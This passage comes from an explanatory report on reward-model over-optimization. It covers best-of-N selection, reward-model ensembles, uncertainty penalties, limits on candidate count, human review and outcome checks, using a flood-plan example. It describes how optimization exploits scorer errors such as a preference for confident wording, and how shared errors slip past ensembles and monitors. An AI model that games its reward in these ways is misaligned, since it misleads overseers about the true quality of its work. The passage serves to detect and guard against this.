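where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of ln *M* by only about 40%. The allowed *K* should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A larger *K* risks exploiting errors, and a smaller one wastes data.

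Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The formula for the data explained 95–99% of the variation in the best gains, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. They tested selection and an idealized form of training, but not a full training run. They also assume that a comparison reveals nothing about plans outside it, so learning a score with only three weights should take less data than the formula suggests.

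A developer can watch for over-optimization with a second reward model. In a 2022 experiment that Lambert describes, Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against the first reward model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first reward model's score no longer carried over to the second's. This test detects only errors peculiar to one half of the data. If raters in both halves liked confident wording, both scores would keep rising.

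### Several reward models

A group of reward models, called an ensemble, can protect against errors that only some of its members make. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that an ensemble almost always outperformed a single model. In best-of-N selection, taking the group's lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average, prevented any visible over-optimization. Using the average alone did not prevent it when 25% of the labels were wrong.

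The benefit depends on how similar the errors are. If *J* models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that a panel of four was worth only about 1.5. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. In the best-of-16 example, four independent models would raise the winner's true quality from 1.25 to 1.58, but four models worth 1.5 raise it only to 1.37.

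In a test on math problems with 32 candidate answers each, Afrin and Shihab found that scoring with five models overestimated the winning answer's quality much less than scoring with one. But the share of correct winners rose by only 2.8 percentage points, and none of the more complex ways to combine the scores clearly beat the plain average.

The city should train separate reward models on ratings from different groups, such as engineers, emergency crews and residents, rather than train the same model several times on the same ratings. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found substantial differences in how they scored the same answers. Those differences came from chance in the training, not from differences between raters. If models trained on different groups' ratings score a plan differently, the reason may be a difference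 in values rather than an error.

### Cautious estimates

A cautious estimate lowers a plan's score when there is reason to doubt it. In the earlier comparison of two flood plans, Y scored −5.4 and X scored −6.0, so Y was better. Now suppose X's chance of serious failure is known from long experience to be between 9% and 11%, while Y uses a new kind of barrier and its chance of serious failure is between 1% and 7%. At the upper ends of these ranges, X scores −(2 + 2 + 2.2) = −6.2 and Y scores −(3 + 2 + 1.4) = −6.4, so the city picks X.

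In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply this idea to text. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, so they subtract the prediction error from the score. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
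|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Harder math (MATH-500) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage. But on the last two tests, ignoring the reward model worked better than using it, so part of the penalty's success came from overriding inaccurate scores. This kind of penalty catches strange plans, but it can also reject good plans for being new, and it misses common faults such as confident wording because they look typical.

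### Fewer candidates

Limiting N reduces the search for extreme errors, but it can also throw away real gains. In the first table, stopping at 16 plans instead of 1,000 lowers the winner's true quality from 2.29 to 1.25. The city therefore needs evidence before choosing a limit. Gui and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Collect scored candidates with known results and split the prompts into two halves.
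2. In the first half, check whether the top-scoring candidates do worse than average.
3. If they do, find the N that gives the best results in that half.
4. Check that limit on the second half.

In the six combinations with bad top scores, these limits raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 candidates. A test with 32 candidates can't show that using 1,000 is safe. The first fall in quality also isn't always the place to stop. Khalaf and colleagues state that true quality changes direction at most once as the number of candidates grows, but Gui and colleagues' theorem allows more changes if quality rises and falls repeatedly as scores increase.

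A developer can also pick at random from the candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. Khalaf and colleagues found that this can avoid over-optimization if the developer tunes the amount of randomness against true scores. The robot study found only a modest benefit. A city choosing one flood plan would do better to have engineers study the top few candidates.

### Group scores and unhurried review

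A plan can have the highest average score even if one group would hate it. A plan that scores 3.0 for homeowners and 0.2 for tenants averages 1.6, so it beats a plan that scores 1.5 for both. Showing the council both groups' scores makes this disagreement visible. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits eight reward models to the shares of votes on each pair, and the models rank answers in distinctly different ways. But vote shares don't identify who holds each view, so these models can't replace separate scores for homeowners and tenants.

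People with enough time should review close cases. If quality and scoring error both have a standard deviation of 1, a plan that scores 0.2 higher than another is actually better only 54% of the time. A lead of 1 raises this to 69%, and a lead of 2 to 84%, so many leads that look decisive are close. The city should also send a plan for review when its reward models or its groups' scores disagree.

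Disagreement between models can't reveal an error they all share, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no other analysis of the scores alone can either. Reviewers should therefore also study a random sample of undisputed winning plans. If 10% of those plans have a serious shared flaw that reviewers would recognize, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

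Later outcomes can expose errors that every rater and model missed. But even an unbiased score will overstate the value of the plans chosen with it. In the best-of-16 example, the city should expect results of about 1.25, not 2.50, and suspect a systematic error only if results are clearly below 1.25. It should also test some plans that didn't win, perhaps in tabletop exercises, because results from the winners alone can't show whether good plans are being rejected.

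Measurements of outcomes contain errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in the measure of true quality looks exactly like an error shared by all the models. Two independent measures, such as a drill and later flood records, can tell the two errors apart. A second language model is a poor substitute for a measured outcome. Afrin and Shihab compared two AI judges meant to measure true quality, and the correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on math and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

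### Errors that survive because the raters are the same

Suppose the city trains four reward models on four separate panels, but all the raters are hurried and underweight risk, as in the earlier example. All four models then score plan X above plan Y. Their scores barely differ, so the cautious estimate also favors X, and generating fewer plans doesn't help. Asking 25 careful raters would probably reveal the mistake, since a majority of them would pick Y about 94% of the time.

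The same applies if all the raters trust confident wording, read "safer" as "less likely to flood", or ignore a town downstream. Using separate panels removes the quirks of individual panels but not the habits, instructions and blind spots they share. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't measure this kind of error, because they treat the labels as the truth. People who work under different conditions can catch some of these errors, and checking outcomes can reveal others. Both checks will miss harm to the town downstream if nobody speaks for it and the city records only its own flooding.

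### A checklist for approving a scorer

Someone asked to approve a scorer should require the following:

1. A separate check rejects plans that break hard constraints, whatever their scores.
2. The developer can say who the raters were, how long they had, and which affected groups are missing.
3. The scorer doesn't prefer longer or more confident copies of the same plan.
4. Tests on plans with known results cover the largest N that the city will use.
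5. Reports give a discounted estimate of the winner's quality, along with each group's score.
6. A written rule sends close and disputed cases to unhurried reviewers, who also see a random sample of the rest and can overrule the score.
7. A named person compares scores with outcomes, and the approval states what result would end the scorer's use.
8. Training a language model against the score requires a new approval.
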